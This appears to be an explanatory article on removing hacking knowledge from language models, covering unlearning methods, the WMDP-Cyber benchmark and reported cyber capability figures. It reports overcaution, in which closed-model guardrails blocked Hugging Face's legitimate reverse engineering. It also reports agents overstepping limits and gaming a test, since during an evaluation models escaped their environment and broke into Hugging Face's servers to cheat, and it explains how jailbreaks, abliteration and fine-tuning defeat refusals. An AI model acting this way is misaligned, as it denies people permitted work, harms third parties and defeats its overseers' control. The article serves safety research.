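# Unlearning cybersecurity knowledge from language models and testing whether it worked

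## What unlearning is and why hacking knowledge is a target

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. It grew out of privacy law, because a company that has to delete someone's records may also have to deal with what a model learned from them. Researchers also began using it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to remove knowledge that could help people do serious harm. Offensive hacking is one of the main targets, along with biological weapons.

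*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced both an unlearning method and a way to score it, including WMDP-Cyber, a public set of 1,987 four-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous hacking knowledge. Researchers usually judge success by a model's accuracy on those questions. It is harder to tell whether the model has stopped being useful to an attacker than to see that its accuracy has fallen. The answer depends on what the knowledge consists of and on what someone trying to recover it can do to the model.

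### How knowledge gets into a model, and what removing it means

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. If the text includes many manuals on network protocols, the model learns to complete sentences about network protocols correctly, and by the end of pretraining it can answer questions that no manual contains.

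According to evidence collected in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models learn most of their core knowledge in this phase, and it is hard to remove afterwards. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the reason: knowledge is spread across the model's parameters and entangled with other knowledge, so a change aimed at one topic tends to damage knowledge of related topics.

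Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt a model to their own documents. It costs very little compared with pretraining. Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning is also the most direct way to undo them, so the low cost helps both developers who want to remove knowledge and anyone who wants to restore it.

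To unlearn a topic, a developer needs a forget set of text representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. The developer then trains the model to change its behaviour on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. Both sets are only samples. A privacy request names particular records, but nobody has a list of everything a model knows about hacking, so the change has to generalise from a limited number of documents to the whole field without affecting other knowledge. Ideally, the model would be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

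### Where a model could help an attacker

Li and colleagues divide a cyberattack into four stages, based on older security work at MITRE and Lockheed Martin. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target, much of it from ordinary search engines and from Shodan, which indexes devices connected to the internet. In weaponization and vulnerability discovery, the attacker looks for a flaw in the target's software (a vulnerability) and writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In exploitation, the attacker launches the exploit to deliver a payload, such as a hidden program or code that crashes the machine. Post-exploitation covers everything after a successful break-in, mostly keeping control of the machine without alerting its owner, often through a covert channel to a server the attacker runs.

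Weaponization is often the hardest of these stages, and against a valuable target it takes considerable skill and sometimes years. But once somebody has packaged an exploit into a ready-made attack framework, people with much less skill can use it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a large share of their questions about this stage.

It is also the stage where a model makes the most difference to a novice. Without AI, a novice depends on exploits that others have packaged, and defenders can patch against those in circulation. A model that writes new exploits on request ends that dependence. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers with no formal security training at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked a model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine,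 and had a complete working exploit by morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a somewhat more typical case, in which a researcher with a background in systems engineering but none in hacking used an AI framework on five tasks from a hacking competition and solved four. The researcher was the only participant and also ran the study, so the result can illustrate the effect but not measure it.

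Experts already have the skill, but a model lets them do more work. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Experts can also write the software that runs a model in a loop, and they can recognize which results are promising.

### How capable models had become by 2026

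The February 2026 assessment of AI hacking in the International AI Safety Report was out of date after about two months. According to the report, as covered by TechInformed, fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without human help. For some years before the assessment went out of date, one could object that models were too poor at hacking for unlearning to matter.

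On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software instead of releasing it to everyone. Carlini and colleagues had asked its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. In another test, on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program executes, on ten fully patched targets.

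Those are the developer's own figures, but outside tests are consistent with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models practical hacking tasks at several levels, the hardest meant for people with ten or more years of experience. No model could complete a task at this expert level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a newer version completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed an attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had managed. Neither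 network had active defenders.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published on 11 June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, found clearer evidence of Mythos Preview's progress in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search for flaws, and that money alone might explain a good part of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw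 and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and ranked its findings better.

The clear gain was in exploit development. This is worrying for anyone considering unlearning, because exploit development is part of weaponization, the stage whose difficulty used to keep novices out.

Other models have since surpassed Mythos Preview. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, although its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and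 a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Abilities like these soon appear in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through the developer's interface. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now expects open models comparable to the Astra pair during 2027.

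### Why refusal training and filters leave the knowledge in place

The usual defence is refusal training, which means fine-tuning a model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. This changes how the model responds when a request looks harmful, but it doesn't remove the knowledge the model would need to answer. When Anthropic tested its public models with their safeguards turned off, they could also build exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Users have also found many ways around refusals with cleverly framed prompts, called jailbreaks. Sometimes retrying is enough. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

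Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can combine them with monitoring, ban abusive accounts, and fix weaknesses as they appear. These protections are useful, but they sit outside the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters off, as Casper and colleagues point out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Users can also remove a model's tendency to refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted over 8,000 entries on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered in this way. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI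 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit development.

The argument for unlearning is that if the knowledge is gone, a jailbreak cannot elicit it, and copies of the weights lack it too. Data filtering, which leaves hazardous text out of the training data, has the same advantage. But a developer has to choose it before pretraining and may discover only after a long and expensive run that it failed. Developers can apply unlearning to a model that already exists.

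A serious objection, though, which Li and colleagues raise against their own method, is that fine-tuning can restore the removed knowledge. They designed the method for closed models, where the provider controls the last changes made to the model, and they state that it does not prevent relearning once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. Unlearning is therefore least certain to work on open-weight models, which need it most. For these models, a developer can reasonably aim to make relearning difficult. Unlearning has achieved something if restoring the ability takes as much data, computing power and know-how as teaching it to a model that never had it, but it adds only an inconvenience if an afternoon of fine-tuning is enough.

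### Four threat cases

Whether an unlearned model is safe enough depends on who or what it must be safe against. Shankar and colleagues classify attackers by their access, from those who can only send prompts to those who have the full weights, and note that most published evaluations assume the weakest kind. For hacking knowledge, it helps to distinguish four cases.

The mildest threat is a user who can only send prompts. This user can rephrase requests, keep trying, or run automated searches for wordings that get past the model's defences, but cannot change the model itself. Removing the knowledge, or even suppressing it well enough that prompts can't bring it out, may be enough to stop this user.

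Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model on examples they upload and use the result, without giving them the weights. A malicious customer could try to train the removed knowledge back in. Li and colleagues propose that the provider apply unlearning after the customer's training, immediately before the model goes into service.

A developer can't counter further attacks on a model by someone who has its weights. That person can fine-tune the model for as long as they can afford to, and can also read and edit its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They may therefore find knowledge that never appears in the model's answers.

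A model can also act harmfully without being asked to. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in infrastructure software, moved through the company's research environment to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. AISI has disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents under evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. No user requested these attacks, so a defence that looks for malicious requests had little to detect. Unlearning might help more here than against someone who has the model's weights, since a model does not normally retrain itself to regain an ability it lacks. But an agent with internet access can look up facts it has lost, so unlearning would hold it back only by removing the skill itself.

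Evidence from one case is a poor guide to another. For example, a model that withstands weeks of jailbreak attempts may be fit to serve through an interface, but a developer learns almost nothing from those attempts about whether its weights are safe to publish.

### Why cyber is a harder target than biology

Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of both biology and hacking, but hacking knowledge may be harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that filtering pretraining data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological hazards in several studies, but whether it can work for abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security remains an open question. Unlearning has to separate the same two abilities after the model has already learned them together.

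Much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues want to keep general computer security knowledge and remove the precursors of serious attacks. Their example of a precursor is reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to see how it works. Malware analysts do this every day. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the guardrails of leading closed models blocked its reverse engineering as if it were an attack, and the company turned to open-weight models instead. An unlearned model would not have helped either. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues suggest keeping an unrestricted version for vetted professionals.

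The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming may be the more fundamental problem. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a good part of what makes a model dangerous is the general skill that programmers pay for, rather than material found in hacking manuals.

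Finally, hacking is a skill as well as a body of facts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and join them into a complete chain. The old OpenBSD flaw, for example, combined a missing check that was harmless by itself with a comparison of numbers that goes wrong only at extreme values. Any competent C programmer could explain either problem, but finding the flaw required seeing that they combine. Nobody had reported the flaw, so the model cannot have recalled it from its training text. Skill matters in biology too, but somebody still has to obtain reagents and equipment and do the laboratory work, whereas a model with access to a computer can carry out every stage of a cyberattack itself. A forget set made of documents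 about hacking covers what people have written about attacks, but it is much less certain that training against those documents weakens the ability to work out a new one.

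## Choosing the text and removing the knowledge

Unlearning begins with choosing the text for the forget set. Li and colleagues chose text for their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and later researchers have chosen differently.

### Three ways to build a forget set

Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for about twenty phrases, such as "fuzzing tutorial", "firmware extraction" and "network tunneling". A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then rated every passage from 0 to 10 for offensive cybersecurity content, and they kept only those that scored 9 or more. To score that high, a passage had to contain enough procedure or code for a reader to carry out an attack. Textbooks and lists of resources that merely discussed hacking were supposed to score low.

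Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that many of the crawled documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons. Before training on the documents, they had another model discard the useless ones and turn the rest into questions and answers. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP-Cyber questions, but they selected passages for their relevance to the topics those questions cover. If accuracy on those questions then falls, the unlearning has generalised from documents to questions, though only within topics that were matched in advance.

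Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, used threat-intelligence reports, in which security researchers describe attacks and the groups behind them. They dropped reports of 500 words or fewer and had GPT-4o grade the others from 0 to 5 for offensive detail. They put reports graded 5 in the forget set and those graded below 2 in the retain set. They discarded the rest, because a text that mixes material to forget with material to retain would push the model in both directions at once.

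This design draws both sets from the same kind of document, so the model can't separate them by style alone. But such reports mostly describe what attackers did after they had a working exploit. They probably contain less about finding a flaw and writing the exploit, the stage where a model helps a novice most. They are also written for defenders, who need the same details to recognise an attack.

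Lang and colleagues also used the reports to repair incomplete unlearning. After a first round, they looked for attack skills the model still had, had GPT-4o extract passages about one of them, and trained the model again on those passages. For Llama-3-8B they chose privilege escalation, gaining more rights on a machine than one is supposed to have. The second round weakened that skill but also slightly reduced the model's general abilities.

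Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, did without collected documents altogether. Their procedure needs only the name of a field:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists ten subfields of cybersecurity.
2. For each subfield it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800.
3. It writes five textbook chapters for each bullet point, which makes 4,000.
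4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

They compared these textbooks with the GitHub crawl and three other forget sets, using two models and three unlearning methods, including RMU. Their score is half the percentage drop in WMDP-Cyber accuracy minus half the average percentage drop on general tests. A model that dropped to chance level on WMDP-Cyber and didn't drop on the general tests would score between 20 and 23. The averages below cover all six combinations of model and method.

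| Forget set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generated textbooks | 17.3 |
| GitHub crawl | 15.0 |
| Generated one-line facts about cybersecurity | 14.1 |
| Scientific papers and abstracts classed as computer science | 7.4 |
| Write-ups of hacking competitions | 4.3 |

The textbooks' lead over the crawl comes from a single combination in which the crawl ruined the model's arithmetic. In the other combinations, the two are close or the crawl is ahead. The competition write-ups did much more damage. With RMU, they cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 75% to 2%, possibly because write-ups consist largely of code and step-by-step reasoning, and a model that can no longer process such text also can't reason through a maths problem.

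It is odd that the textbooks work at all, because the samples that Zhu and colleagues print are defensive. One passage explains how a security team learns from an incident, and another recommends that organisations share threat intelligence. Yet the textbooks lowered accuracy on questions about attacks roughly as much as hacking instructions did. For cybersecurity, the elaborate procedure for producing the textbooks also made little difference. Chapters on the field requested from GPT-4o-mini with no subfields, levels or bullet points scored 16.9 on average.

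The most likely explanation is that these methods respond to a text's subject and hardly distinguish attack from defence. Results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, support this. After RMU, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the exam's computer security questions fell from 77% to 29% with the textbooks and to 25%, which is chance level, with the crawl. A carefully filtered forget set therefore doesn't guarantee precise removal, and the retain set and the method matter at least as much.

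### Why RMU's retain set is Wikipedia

Li and colleagues collected a retain set about computing by searching GitHub for ordinary subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development. They ended up training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead.

They had found that RMU works better when the forget and retain sets differ clearly in content. RMU disturbs the model's activations on forget text and keeps them steady on retain text. A tutorial on exploiting memory errors and a tutorial on operating systems both explain how a program lays out its memory, so if the first is forget text and the second is retain text, training tries to disturb and preserve the same activations. The retain text can then restore knowledge that the forget text was meant to remove. Using Wikipedia articles on history or football as retain text avoids this conflict.

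Encyclopedia text contains almost no information about where hazardous computing knowledge ends and harmless knowledge begins. Li and colleagues tested three models on MMLU's computer security questions before and after RMU. Accuracy fell from 65% to 45% for Zephyr-7B, from 84% to 46% for Yi-34B and from 80% to 58% for Mixtral-8x7B. On college computer science, no model lost more than six points. So the damage was mostly limited to security knowledge, but it included introductory material that any system administrator needs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, and they published the unused computing text so that others could try it with later methods.

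### Gradient ascent and NPO

In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training computes how each weight affects this loss and moves the weights so that the loss falls. Gradient ascent runs the same calculation on the forget set but moves the weights the opposite way. After each step, the model is a little less likely to continue a hacking tutorial correctly.

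Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The weights therefore keep changing long after the model has stopped reproducing the text. The same weights also carry grammar and general knowledge, so these deteriorate too. When Lang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B, its score for fluent conversation fell from 5.6 to 1.0 on a scale where 1 means incoherent, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 62% to 29%.

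Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. It adapts a technique that trains assistants on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here the forget text is the rejected answer, and there is no preferred one. NPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If r is the probability that the current model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the original gave it, the loss is

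(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the original. Training lowers this loss by making r smaller. Each update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is also 1 and the two methods behave identically. As r shrinks, the factor shrinks towards zero.

Lang and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose a passage has 500 tokens and the model has become 4.5% less likely to produce each of them. The whole passage is then about ten billion times less likely than before, so r^β is 0.1 and the push has dropped to 18% of its original strength. With gradient ascent, the push would still be at full strength.

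In their experiments, NPO's slower unlearning was not enough on its own, and Llama-3-8B's fluency also fell to 1.0. Adding a retain term helped. There are two common designs for this term. One is ordinary training on the retain set alongside the unlearning. The other penalises the model when its predictions on retain text differ from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

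With ordinary training on the retain set added, NPO kept fluency at 5.2 and MMLU accuracy at 60%, but accuracy on Lang and colleagues' own hacking questions fell only from 62% to 50%. Gradient ascent with the same addition lowered accuracy on the hacking questions to 17%, but fluency fell to 4.0. With both methods, the penalty on changed predictions left most of the hacking accuracy in place, and fluency still collapsed. None of these combinations removed the knowledge and left the model fully usable.

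Lang and colleagues also tried task vectors. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, rather than training against it, so the copy gets better at predicting hacking text. The developer then records how each weight changed and subtracts a multiple of those changes from the original weights, which should make the model worse at predicting that text. In their test on Llama-3-8B, this also destroyed fluency, yet accuracy on the hacking questions was still 56%. The method also requires the developer to build a more hazardous model first and keep it secure.

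### RMU

RMU works on the model's activations rather than its predictions. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and the next layer computes a new vector from it. RMU alters the vectors for hazardous text at an early layer so that later layers can't use them.

The developer first chooses a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. A setting c determines how far to stretch it. For forget text, the loss is the squared distance between each token's vector and the target c·u, averaged over the tokens:

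forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the vector that the model in training computes for token t at the chosen layer. For retain text, the target is whatever the original model computed, written h₀(t):

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The total is a weighted sum, in which α sets how much the retain text counts:

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

This example uses vectors with two entries, though real ones have thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8), and let α be 100. A token in a hacking tutorial starts with the vector (1, 2), and its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A token in a Wikipedia article has the vector (2, 1), and its retain loss is 0 because training hasn't changed it yet. The total loss is 61.

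After some training, the hacking token has moved to (5, 7), which leaves a forget loss of 1 + 1 = 2. The same weight changes have moved the Wikipedia token slightly, to (2.1, 0.9), for a retain loss of 0.02. Multiplied by 100, the retain loss adds 2, for a total of 4. Suppose further training brought the hacking token exactly to (6, 8) but moved the Wikipedia token to (2.3, 0.8). The forget loss would be 0 and the retain loss 0.13, for a total of 13. Training therefore settles nearer the first solution. With α at 1, the totals would be 2.02 and 0.13, so training would settle nearer the second, which changes the Wikipedia token more.

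In the example, the hacking token's vector has grown from a length of 2.2 to 8.6. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method works because later layers don't process such long vectors well. An earlier version of their method steered activations in a chosen direction, towards those of a novice in the subject. They found that the added length was the part that mattered, so they replaced the chosen direction with a random one.

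RMU takes little compute. It changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, and Li and colleagues needed at most 500 batches of text. To remove both biology and hacking knowledge, they alternated updates between the two subjects. But each model needs its own search for settings. They used a c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two models, and their values of α ranged from 350 to 1,600.

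The method can have almost no effect if the settings or text are poorly chosen. When Lang and colleagues ran RMU on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on their hacking questions fell only from 62% to 59%. They had copied the settings from Zephyr-7B, and their retain set was reports closely related to the forget set. Li and colleagues had avoided this similarity by using Wikipedia. Either choice could explain the small drop, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

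A model treated with RMU tends to answer hazardous questions with gibberish, so a user can easily tell that something is missing, and an attacker learns which topics the developer targeted. Li and colleagues also concede that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

### Training refusal, and LIRA

Refusal training uses a forget set of hazardous requests, each paired with a polite refusal, and trains the model on them with the ordinary text-prediction loss. The model stays fluent, but the training only has to change the first few words of its answers.

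Easley and Farquhar suspect that this is why refusals are easy to get around. A model may decline a harmful request in plain English but comply when digits replace some of the letters. They hypothesize that safety training barely changes how the model represents a request internally, and instead changes the answer just before the model produces it. As a rough check, they compared the activations for harmful requests before and after applying a standard method, and found them almost unchanged.

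Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) changes how the model represents the request. In its basic form, it uses pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one to which the model responds acceptably. Training makes the model's predictions after the harmful request match the original model's predictions after the other request. The model could achieve this through late changes that affect only the answer, so LIRA discards the part of each weight update that comes directly from the answer's tokens. The rest of the update has to pass through the request's tokens, which pushes the model to represent the harmful request as if it were the other one.

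Unlearning needs a different version, because there are no natural pairs. It is easy to find an answer that explains an exploit, but hard to write down what a model ignorant of exploits would have said. Easley and Farquhar replace the pairs with a classifier, a second network that receives the model's activations for a request and estimates the probability that the request belongs to the forget set. Training then alternates between two steps:

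1. The model stays fixed while the classifier learns to tell hacking questions from ordinary computing questions.
2. The classifier stays fixed while the model's middle layers change, so that hacking questions get a lower probability. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary computing questions close to those of the original.

The classifier then trains again on the altered activations and finds any differences the previous round left. The loop continues until hacking questions and ordinary computing questions produce nearly the same activations.

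One attraction of this design is its retain set, which consists of questions about general computing drawn from text that Li and colleagues had collected and set aside. RMU could not use such closely related material without a conflict, but LIRA depends on it because the classifier has to find what distinguishes hacking from the topics most like it. On Gemma 2 9B, LIRA lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 58% to 37% with almost no loss on the computing questions. The 37% partly reflects a choice of threshold, since training was set to stop once accuracy fell below 38%.

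LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterwards, and Easley and Farquhar do not guarantee that it removes the knowledge rather than making it impossible to express. The mechanism also gives reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone, because a model that represents a question about exploits as a question about file systems will give a harmless answer even if everything it learned about exploits is still in its weights.

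### Leaving the material out of pretraining

All these methods have to undo something the model has already learned. Data filtering avoids this by removing hazardous documents before pretraining. The developer runs a classifier over the whole collection of text and removes the documents it flags. An attacker who has the weights then needs text on the subject to teach it to the model.

Developers who filter training data may find out late that it failed. Filtering is also a blunt instrument, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to sell a full version to vetted security firms and a restricted one to the public would have to pretrain twice. To offer every combination of four hazardous subjects, it would need 16 models.

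A more basic objection, from Lang and colleagues, is that retraining on cleaned data can remove the influence of particular documents but not a harmful ability, because such abilities often arise from many scattered signals in the training data. This argument seems strong for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming that a filter would leave in.

### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that is meant to provide the benefits of many filtered models from a single training run. The model learns the hazardous material, but only in a part that the developer can later delete. AE Studio, a software and research company, developed GRAM with Anthropic.

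A standard model has a block of neurons in every layer that stores much of its knowledge. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds several smaller blocks beside it, one for each hazardous subject. The small blocks for one subject, taken across all layers, form its module. Each batch of training text carries a label, and the label determines which weights may change:

1. On general text, the core learns in the usual way.
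2. On cybersecurity text, both the core and the cybersecurity module take part in the prediction, but only the module's weights change. The core is frozen for that batch.

The module can therefore build on general knowledge without passing anything back. What the model learns from text labelled as cybersecurity accumulates in the module, and deleting the module after training removes it. In GRAM, the labels alone determine where a subject is stored. Some other large models are also divided into blocks, called experts, but they learn during training which block handles which token, so a subject can end up in any of them. GRAM's design still needs tuning, because the training also switches modules on at random, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* warns that doing this too often makes the modules interfere with the core.

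The first experiment used computer-generated children's stories, each labelled by topic, and a very small model of 26 million parameters. The researchers switched off one topic at a time and compared the resulting model with one trained from scratch without stories on that topic. The two models performed almost identically.

In the second experiment, researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers. They assigned modules to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised hazardous code. According to Anthropic, deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as leaving the subject's text out of training, and general performance did not suffer.

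They then tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on a small amount of the hazardous text. This was about as hard as it was with a filtered model, whereas a little fine-tuning was enough to restore the knowledge in a model that had learned everything and then gone through unlearning. This suggests that the methods described above, which are applied to a finished model, are closer to suppressing knowledge than to removing it.

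Like GRAM, LoRA can produce a removable part. It is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that pretraining a model on filtered data and then teaching it each hazardous subject through LoRA also confined the hazardous knowledge to a removable part. A developer who already filters could therefore add an optional cybersecurity component without changing pretraining.

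The third experiment repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size. In larger models, the difference between having a module and lacking it was greater, and restoring the knowledge took relatively more training. Both trends are encouraging for models beyond this range, but 5 billion parameters is still small, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

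The approach would especially suit open-weight models, because a developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights and keep the full version for vetted customers. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic and AE Studio both took part in the research, so the endorsement is not independent.

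The main weakness in the evidence is that the researchers measured how well the models predicted text from each subject, not whether they could complete a task. A model without its cybersecurity module will be worse at predicting the next word of an exploit tutorial, because it has never learned the names of the tools or the usual order of the steps. But it may be no worse at finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, because its core learned to program from ordinary code that was not labelled for a module. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them.

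## The usual test, multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP-Cyber

Researchers usually compare forget sets and unlearning methods by testing models on WMDP-Cyber. It is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that also covers biology and chemistry and cost over $200,000 to develop. When Li and colleagues published WMDP in 2024, governments and AI companies already tested models for hazardous abilities, but they kept those tests private, and each covered only a few specific ways of causing harm. Outside researchers could not use them to find out whether an unlearning method worked.

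### What the questions cover

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In computing, the lowest level is general security knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level consists of precursors to finding and exploiting flaws, such as reverse engineering. The highest level is the ability to do serious damage, for example by attacking a power grid. The questions are meant to test only the middle level. Li and colleagues hope that a model that loses the middle level will also lose the highest one, while keeping the lowest.

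Li and colleagues left out the highest level because a public list of questions and answers about attacking power grids would help attackers. Instead they looked for knowledge that an attacker needs along the way. A cyberweapon has several components, including a way to infect a machine, a trigger and a payload, and a model without knowledge of these components should be of little help in building the weapon. Many components have innocent uses, so they chose ones used mainly for attacks.

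This reasoning is sound only if an attacker can't easily replace the missing knowledge. That is doubtful in hacking, because many of the tools in the questions have public manuals, so a web search may be enough to replace what unlearning removed about them.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first described how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions that such an attacker would have to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and Li and colleagues dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed the biology and chemistry questions but not the hacking questions, because sensitive material was mainly a concern in biology and chemistry.

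| Category | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1% |
| Weaponization: reading assembly code | 283 | 14% |
| Weaponization: reviewing functions | 300 | 15% |
| Weaponization: dissecting network packets | 298 | 15% |
| Weaponization: other | 361 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 14% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9% |

More than 60% of the questions are about weaponization. Only 20 are about reconnaissance, so each one changes that stage's score by five percentage points.

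The categories also test different abilities. Questions on exploitation and post-exploitation are largely about well-known attack frameworks such as Metasploit, and a model can answer them from memory. The 44% of questions that cover assembly code (the readable form of a processor's instructions), functions and network packets require interpreting code or data, which is closer to general programming skill. A model could therefore score badly because it has forgotten facts about hacking or because it has become worse at reading code.

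### How a letter becomes a score

A program gives the model each question in the same form: an introductory line, the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:", with no worked examples. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

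Suppose the model assigns a probability of 12% to A, 31% to B, 22% to C and 5% to D, with the other 30% spread over tokens that aren't answers. Its answer is B, the most likely of the four letters. The answer would also be B if the model had given it 99%, so the score doesn't measure confidence. The model doesn't have to explain its choice, or even be able to write a sentence.

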